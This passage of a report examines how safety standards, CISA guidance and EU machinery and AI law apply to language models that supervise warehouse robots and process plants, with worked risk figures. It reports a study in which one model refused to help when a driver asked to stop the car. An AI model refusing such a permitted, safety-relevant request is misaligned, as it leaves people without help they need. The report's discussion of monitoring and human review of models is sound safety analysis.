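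UL 4600 sets no pass mark and no acceptable level of risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that whoever writes the safety case also has to define what "safe" means in it. An independent assessor then checks the safety case. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor, explains that the assessor may work for the same company and mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. The development team makes the deeper technical assessment.

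The most useful part of UL 4600 for a language model is probably the safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold, tied to one claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and somebody has to act. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes lagging indicators, such as collisions, from leading ones, such as unexpected emergency stops, which can give a warning before anyone is hurt. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone.

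### A safety case for a warehouse

A warehouse might use mobile robots to carry shelves to people who pick out the goods. A language model on a server reads the orders, the robots' status and notes from the shift manager, and outputs assignments such as `assign(robot=12, shelf="A7", station=3)`. Ordinary software checks each assignment against written rules. Each robot plans its own route and stops for people, so the model is a supervisor on the scale of authority levels. UL 4600 would let the owner treat the robots, the server and the model as one "item" and assess them together.

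A scenario in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) suggests that a model which only assigns tasks could still hurt people. The paper is a proposal from Amazon Robotics and does not involve a language model. In the scenario, a system designed for 20 robots has to handle 50, and its delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds although no part has failed. At 2 metres per second, the added delay means a robot travels 32 centimetres further before it begins to react. A language model could cause the same delay by sending too many robots to one area.

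The top claim might read: "The robot fleet, including the language model that assigns its tasks, is acceptably safe for moving shelves in this warehouse, with at most 40 robots in a zone and trained staff." The limit of 40 comes from Negri's proposal, and the rest of the case is hypothetical.

| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs | Where present evidence runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every robot slows and stops for people, whatever its task | Stopping tests at full speed and load, with a failed sensor, and with 40 robots in a zone | Long trials at full density; in March 2026 Amazon Robotics had yet to schedule the pilots for its proposal |
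| 2. The checking software blocks every assignment that breaks a written rule | A hazard analysis that produces the rules, a test of each rule, and proof that the map matches the floor | Dangers for which nobody wrote a rule, and changes that are not yet on the map |
| 3. Of the assignments that pass the check, fewer than one in 100,000 is hazardous | Realistic test cases with known answers, and an error count for the exact model version in use | Almost at once; there seems to be no published error rate for this task |

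Engineers know how to support the first two sub-claims, and only the third depends on the model being right. For example, the shift manager might write, "Technician on a ladder in aisle 7 until three." The map still shows the aisle as open, so the checking software won't flag a problem, and a robot's scanner may not recognise a person whose feet are two metres off the floor. If the model misses the note, a robot carrying a tall shelf may knock the ladder over.

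The figure of one in 100,000 shows why the missing error rates matter. Say the warehouse makes 3 million assignments a year, one hazardous assignment in 10,000 injures somebody, and the owner accepts 0.003 injuries a year from this cause. If *r* is the share of assignments that are hazardous, then

3,000,000 × *r* × 0.0001 ≤ 0.003

and *r* can be at most 0.00001. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes about 3/*r* = 300,000 assignments without a hazardous one, or 30 days at 10,000 a day. That is quite feasible compared with the centuries of running time that some safety functions would need. But somebody has to recognise every hazardous assignment, including those that end harmlessly, and the one in 10,000 is a guess. If it is really one in 1,000, the test takes 300 days.

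The owner would then use indicators to monitor the assumptions. For example, the owner might claim that the checking software rejects no more than two assignments in 1,000. If rejections rise to ten in 1,000 after an update, the model has changed in a way that needs investigation, even if every bad assignment was blocked. This indicator would not catch the ladder, because no rule was broken. Ratiu and colleagues acknowledge that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within limits. They propose a second layer of monitoring to flag any loss that occurred without a warning from the lower-level indicators.

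### Has anyone used them this way?

Searches up to December 2026 found no published case of either document being applied to a factory, building or warehouse. This is limited evidence, since UL 4600 does not require companies to publish their safety cases. The nearest examples involve other standards. Negri compares the Amazon Robotics proposal with ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, and the AI report TR 5469, among others. According to a press release carried by Barchart, UL Solutions certified Tally, a robot that checks supermarket shelves, to UL 3300, a standard for service robots. UL also has a standard for automated mobile platforms, but the changes listed in UL's *Automated Mobile Platforms (AMPs)* (2026) concern matters such as voltage, impact and vibration, not AI.

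The one clear example involving a language model is in a car. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) drafted a safety argument for a system that turns a driver's spoken request into a vehicle command, using ISO/PAS 8800 for part of it. They tested four models on 30 requests. When the driver asked to stop, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help. When the speech software returned empty text instead of "Slow down and move to the right lane", the system, running Claude Opus 4.5, selected a change to the left lane. One response from Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 103 seconds.

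Feakins and colleagues concluded that the argument was incomplete, partly because nobody had established how a safety monitor for such a model would work. Thirty requests can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is, and current models may well avoid these particular mistakes. The empty text is still a useful warning for the warehouse, where the checking software should reject any assignment it cannot trace to a real order. Delay matters less there because a robot without a new task can wait.

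### Should other industries borrow the methods?

UL Solutions' *Applying Automotive AI Safety Lessons to Robotics and Automation* argues that car makers met these problems first and that safety cases, scenario tests and monitoring in use should transfer to warehouses and factories. UL Solutions sells such assessments, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is reasonable because a safety case requires its author to write down assumptions that would otherwise go unrecorded. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers AI outside a safety function if engineers can allocate safety requirements to it, as is the case for the warehouse model. ISO allows the document to serve as a reference for AI elements outside the vehicle that have no guidance of their own, although ISO probably had roadside equipment in mind.

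One objection is that a language model has no fixed operating conditions. The stop-sign detector receives images of a known size from a known camera on a defined set of roads, while the shift manager can type anything. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, asks who or what handles a departure from the environment that a safety case describes. This is easier to answer for a warehouse than for a public road, because the owner controls the building. A conventional dispatching program can take over when a request falls outside the permitted kinds. The manager could also close the aisle with the ladder by pressing a button on the map instead of typing a note, which would let the checking software enforce the closure, although replacing notes with buttons leaves less for the language model to do.

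Suppliers also change their models. An owner who can't run a fixed version on site can contract for one, and replay recorded assignments on the next version before accepting it. UL 4600 requires analysis of how a software update affects safety, and it ties indicator data to the configuration that produced them. The count toward 300,000 assignments would still have to restart with each version, so if a supplier updated its model every month, the owner would never have enough evidence.

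The objection about training data is the hardest to answer. Hawkins's team could find the German signs and remove them, but a company that rents a language model can't inspect what the model learned from. Feakins and colleagues describe this as a basic break with how car makers have assured machine learning. The break is not complete, because Hawkins's detector started from a network that somebody else had trained for an autonomous truck, but the team knew that network's purpose and trained it further on their own data. The warehouse owner can similarly assemble its own test data by collecting old orders and notes and having experienced dispatchers mark the dangerous assignments. Testing on this data gives evidence of how the model behaves on familiar cases, but it does not meet ISO's requirements for the training data, so the owner could borrow from ISO/PAS 8800 but would not conform to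 it.

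## Are the safety standards being applied or bypassed?

Companies mostly apply safety standards to the equipment and people around a language model, not to the model itself. They leave conventional protection in place or have engineers approve the model's output before it reaches the plant. Both arrangements can comply with the standards, and none of the deployments described so far clearly bypasses a standard. The greater risk is probably that a company lets a model change setpoints or alarm limits without updating the safety analysis, which was based on how the plant ran before.

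### Four ways to handle the model

| Practice | Documented example | Does it satisfy the standards? |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying the function that the model performs | None among the vendors discussed. UL Solutions certified the shelf-checking robot Tally, but not a language model | Only with evidence that nobody yet knows how to produce for a language model |
| Keeping the model outside the safety function, behind independent protection | Yokogawa and JSR kept the existing interlocks when AI took over a distillation column, although that AI used reinforcement learning | Yes, if the protection can cope with the model's mistakes |
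| Using the model as an engineering tool whose output people approve | KUKA's engineers run plant-specific tests on generated code. Rockwell's assistant can explain safety-related code but not change it | Yes, if the checks catch the errors that matter |
| Making no safety analysis | Hard to document, because a company that skips the analysis has nothing to publish | No, if a standard or law that applies to the use requires one |

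A company may do a hazard analysis without publishing it. Honeywell and Borouge have not disclosed what the AI at Ruwais could change, so outsiders cannot tell which practice they followed. But a petrochemical complex would very probably have analysed the hazards of such a trial.

A company does not necessarily breach a standard by using a language model without a formal safety analysis. IEC standards bind a company only where a law, a regulator or a contract requires them, and they deal with safety functions. In the Yokohama office, GPT-4 chose comfort temperatures and people entered them by hand, so no safety function depended on the model. A company would be bypassing the standards if it let a model decide when a boiler's burner stops, or claimed that the model reduces risk, without the evidence that the applicable standard requires.

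### How a poor supervisor weakens good protection

IEC 61511, the process-industry standard based on IEC 61508, does not require a plant's ordinary control system to meet the rules for safety systems. It relies on separate protection to cope when ordinary control fails. The frequency of hazardous events is then roughly

*H* = *D* × *P*

where *D* is the number of times a year that the process needs the protection system (its demands) and *P* is the probability that the system fails when needed.

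Suppose a reactor needs its protection system 0.1 times a year, and the system fails on one in 100 of those demands. Then *H* = 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 hazardous events a year, or one in 1,000 years. If a language model starts choosing the setpoints and its poor choices raise demands to 0.5 a year, *H* becomes 0.005, or one event in 200 years. The protection system has not changed and would still pass every inspection. To bring *H* back to 0.001, the system would have to fail no more than once in 500 demands.

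The owner would be slow to notice this from experience. Even at the higher rate, the plant has a 61% chance of going its first year without a demand. If demands arrive at random, an owner who investigates after two or more in the first three years would catch the fivefold increase only 44% of the time. Alarms occur far more often than shutdowns, so counting alarms would give an earlier warning.

The figure of 0.1 comes from a limit in the standard. Ed Marszal, president of the process-safety consultancy Kenexis and a member of the American committee that works on the standard, explains the clause on the company's podcast. The limit is one dangerous control failure per 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 a year, the same as in IEC 61508. Most companies round this to 0.1 and use it for every control loop.

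Engineers often complain that assuming one such failure per loop every ten years is too pessimistic, and Marszal largely agrees. At that rate, a small plant with 100 loops would have ten a year, which few plants see. But an owner who assumes a lower rate is in effect claiming that the loop meets SIL 1, and has to design and maintain it accordingly. Marszal also urges caution because engineers can usually change an ordinary control loop without management of change, the formal review that plants use for modifications.

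The 0.1 figure is only a minimum. It is a generic assumption about conventional loops, and nobody derived it for a loop whose setpoints come from a language model. An analysis that still uses 0.1 after a plant adds the model may look compliant even if the true figure is 0.5. If changes to ordinary control don't go through formal review, a plant could also let the model write setpoints without anyone reopening the analysis.

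### How much credit ordinary control can get

Ordinary control can also count as protection, within limits. Kenexis gives the example of a fired heater, in which a flame heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow drops, the tubes can overheat and burst, so the safety system cuts off the fuel. Restarting the heater is slow and expensive, so many plants delay that shutdown and program the ordinary control system to turn the flame down to a minimum first.

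IEC 61511 lets the owner assume that such a layer reduces risk by a factor of ten at most. If the flow fails 0.1 times a year and the safety system fails once in 100 demands, the frequency of a burst tube is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year.

The standard also allows the ordinary control system to appear at most twice in one accident scenario, including the failure that starts it. In the heater, the faulty flow controller that starts the scenario is the first appearance and the minimum flame is the second. A high-temperature alarm shown through the same control system would be a third, so the owner gets no credit for it, even if a language model on that system explains the alarm.

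To receive any credit, a layer must also be independent of whatever started the problem, and the owner must be able to test and audit it, secure it against tampering and control changes to it. A cloud model that its supplier updates without notice would fail several of these conditions. Marszal adds that a second controller on standby does not make a control system redundant for this purpose.

### Setpoints, alarms and bypasses

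These calculations multiply the probabilities because they assume that the layers fail independently. A model with broad write access can break that assumption. Suppose it misreads a maintenance note about the heater and lowers both the flow setpoint and the flow at which the flame turns down. The same mistake has caused the flow problem and disabled the first defence. That defence no longer cuts the frequency by a factor of ten, so the frequency rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 a year. If the model also raises the number of flow problems to 0.5 a year, the frequency is 0.005 a year, which is 50 times the figure in the plant's safety analysis.

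The model does not need access to the safety system to do damage of this kind:

- Setpoints: a reactor runs at 80 °C and shuts down at 95 °C. Running it at 90 °C may improve the yield, but it cuts the margin from 15 degrees to five, so ordinary fluctuations cause more demands.
- Alarms: if the model raises an alarm limit to reduce nuisance alarms, operators have less time to respond. The safety analysis may still give them credit for responding in time.
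- Bypasses: technicians sometimes switch off a protective function to test a sensor. If it is off for 1% of the year (about 88 hours), its average probability of failure rises from 0.01 to 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0199, almost double. A model that merely advises operators to extend a bypass could have this effect.

Shared sensors cause a similar problem. If the model and the protection system rely on the same faulty transmitter, the model may push the process towards the limit without the protection system detecting it. Marszal makes the same point about conventional control, where a sensor whose failure started the problem cannot also count as protection against it.

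A separate shutdown system is not enough to keep the model outside a plant's safety functions. The plant should also prevent the model from writing to alarm limits, bypasses or protective settings, and use conventional software to keep the model's setpoints within a range covered by the safety analysis. Siemens avoids these problems by keeping its engineering agent entirely away from the running plant, but it can do this only because the agent does not have to supervise anything.

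### What CISA and its partners advise

The most direct official advice is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the American agency CISA published on 3 December 2025 with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries. Its strongest statement is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The agencies use "safety" to mean functional safety, the protection of people and property from equipment that malfunctions.

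The agencies' two main reasons for that statement are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own, and that a language model can hallucinate, giving operators plausible but false information. They add elsewhere that people often cannot work out how a model reached its answer, so errors are hard to diagnose and audit. They also warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

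Models have improved a great deal since December 2025, which weakens the first reason somewhat but doesn't remove the others. A model that is right far more often may still be impossible to audit, and no one has established how to certify it.

The advice leaves room for argument about what a safety decision is. Stopping a burner at 95 °C clearly is one. Raising a reactor's setpoint from 80 to 90 °C for a better yield looks like a production decision, but it can raise the demand rate as described above. The agencies deal with such cases through more general advice:

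- Owners should limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.
- The plant should send data out to the AI system instead of giving that system permanent access to the plant's network. For an adviser, this removes the route by which it could change a setpoint.
- A process that uses AI should be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control, with set thresholds for doing so.
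- Logs should record the AI under its own identity, separate from any human user's. This would help with the difficulty, noted earlier, of telling an engineer's changes from an agent's.
- Vendors should tell customers if they discover that the AI can give improper advice, and customers should be able to switch AI features off.

The NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, tells owners in its summary to integrate AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025).

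All of this is voluntary, so Honeywell's use of a language model inside the plant's operations network is not a breach. Honeywell also has experts verify the model's instructions beforehand, which is consistent with the agencies' concern about hallucination.

The reactions quoted in SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* were favourable. Marcus Fowler, who heads Darktrace Federal, agreed that language models create an unacceptable risk where human safety is at stake, because they are unpredictable and their answers are hard to explain. James Maude of BeyondTrust wanted companies to limit standing access further, so that one stolen identity could do less damage. Darktrace and BeyondTrust both sell security products, and Darktrace contributed to the guidance, so these reactions don't show how well the advice works in a plant. Of the six companies the agencies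 name as contributors, only BP operates process plants.

In *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (Larson, 2026), Mark Robens of Siemens Energy says that AI in power plants depends on trusted control and cyber-security. Siemens Energy supplies power plant control systems, so this view also suits its business.

### Can people catch the mistakes?

Much of this advice relies on a person noticing when the model is wrong. The studies of controller code described earlier measured how often models make mistakes, but not how often a reviewing engineer finds them. The errors known to have been caught, such as ABB's miswired valve signal, do not show how many others were missed.

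Many bad programs could get through review. In PLCWorld, 37% of the cases in which GPT-5.5's code passed the entry check ended in failure, a safety violation or both. If each case counts as a separate program, and reviewers reject 90% of the bad programs and none of the good ones, about 6% of the programs they approve are still bad. If they reject only half of the bad ones, about 23% of the approved programs are bad.

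A setpoint that moves the wrong way on a confirmation screen is much easier to notice than an output that is wrong for a single scan. In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) classify the uses of language models in safety-critical engineering by how observable the output is, how autonomous the model is, and how much impact its work has. This is a sensible way to decide where review is enough. They conclude that the models can be very useful to engineers but are a significant source of risk without safeguards.

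Thomas and Wagner also examine how much engineers trust these tools, and they treat both over-reliance and unjustified rejection as risks. Over-reliance could cancel much of the benefit of a better model. In the earlier example, one program in ten contains a dangerous error and checks catch nine in ten of these, so 1% of all programs reach the plant with a dangerous error. If a newer model made such errors in only 2% of its programs, but reviewers came to trust it and caught only half of them, the figure would still be 1%.

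False alarms in a model's advice can have the opposite effect and lead people to ignore the model. Suppose an assistant checks 1,000 shifts, ten of which have a real fault. It detects nine of them and wrongly reports a fault in 5% of the other 990 shifts, or about 50. Only nine of its 59 warnings, or roughly 15%, are real. An operator who learns to dismiss the warnings will usually be right, but will also dismiss the real ones. This is why CISA tells owners to compare false positives with how often real faults occur.

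CISA also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. CISA gives no measurements, so the size of the effect in control rooms is uncertain. If a safety analysis assumes that operators respond correctly to nine alarms in ten, but lack of practice reduces this to seven in ten, the failure probability of that layer of protection rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The hazardous event then becomes three times as frequent, even with no change in how the equipment performs.

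CISA's remedies include training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. Regularly operating without the AI would also keep operators' skills in use and show how much they had come to depend on it. At JSR's column, for example, operators used to set the valves by hand, and somebody should still know how to do so after years of automatic operation.

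### What European law adds

Safety standards are usually voluntary, but a manufacturer that sells machinery in the European Union has legal duties whether or not it follows them. In December 2026 the rules are in the middle of a change:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | The Machinery Directive of 2006 |
| From 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the directive |
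| From 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for uses listed in its Annex III, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity |
| From 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in certain regulated products |
| By 2 August 2028 | Equivalent AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

The later dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. The AI Act's high-risk rules, on matters such as risk management, data, documentation and human oversight, would have applied to machinery directly. Under the amendment, the European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Pressure equipment and gas appliances remain under the AI Act's direct rules, so AI that protects a boiler may face a different procedure from AI that protects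 a press.

#### Which models count as safety components

The amended AI Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce such risks. The explanatory part of the law excludes systems that only assist users, optimise performance, automate work or provide convenience.

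Most of the language models described so far would fall within that exclusion. A model that chooses setpoints to save energy, for example, optimises performance. A British government memorandum, reproduced in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) because the machinery rules apply in Northern Ireland, concludes that products whose AI only optimises or automates are not high-risk, and many vendors will probably read the law the same way. But a model whose failure could make a boiler overheat arguably meets the other half of the definition, which does not depend on the intended purpose.

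For machinery, AI is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product belongs to a category where the Machinery Regulation provides for outside assessment. According to the memorandum, relatively few current products are likely to meet both conditions.

#### Who has to check the machine

According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the Machinery Regulation's list of products that need stricter assessment includes safety components with fully or partially "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), from the EU's machinery expert group, confirm that an independent body must assess products in the stricter part of the list. Manufacturers can assess products in the other part themselves if they fully apply suitable harmonised standards, which the EU has officially recognised for this purpose.

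It is unclear whether a language model that no longer learns after installation is "self-evolving". The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that most machine-learning components are, because their behaviour emerged from training. On a narrower reading, the term covers only systems that keep changing in use. Intertek sells assessments and would gain from the broader reading, but the narrower one would exempt fixed models from a check that exists largely because trained systems are unpredictable. The official guide to the regulation was still in preparation in April 2026.

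The EU's Machinery Regulation does not exempt machines whose code was written by a language model. Its definition of a safety component includes software, and the manufacturer is responsible for the finished machine. According to *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*, a Spanish trade article published by Interempresas, new machines must, from 20 January 2027, identify the software they need to operate safely and collect evidence of every intervention in it, including authorised ones. That should make later changes easier to trace.

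Owners may take on duties too. Baker McKenzie notes that the regulation defines "substantial modification" and requires those who modify machinery to assess the risk. A factory that connects an agent to an existing press could therefore have to do an analysis that the press's manufacturer never did.

#### The gap until 2028

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that the change leaves safeguards for workers uncertain for two years. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not brake. The driver has no record that could show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that the general health and safety requirements for machinery continue to apply in the meantime. The forklift would be unsafe under those rules too. The more specific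 duties, on matters such as training data, logging and human oversight, would help the driver find out what went wrong, but they do not apply until 2028.

Manufacturers may use the AI Act's harmonised standards during the gap, but few are available. An October 2026 update to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By the time of that update, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI. It covers the provider's quality management and doesn't give manufacturers a harmonised method for showing that a particular model will stop the forklift.
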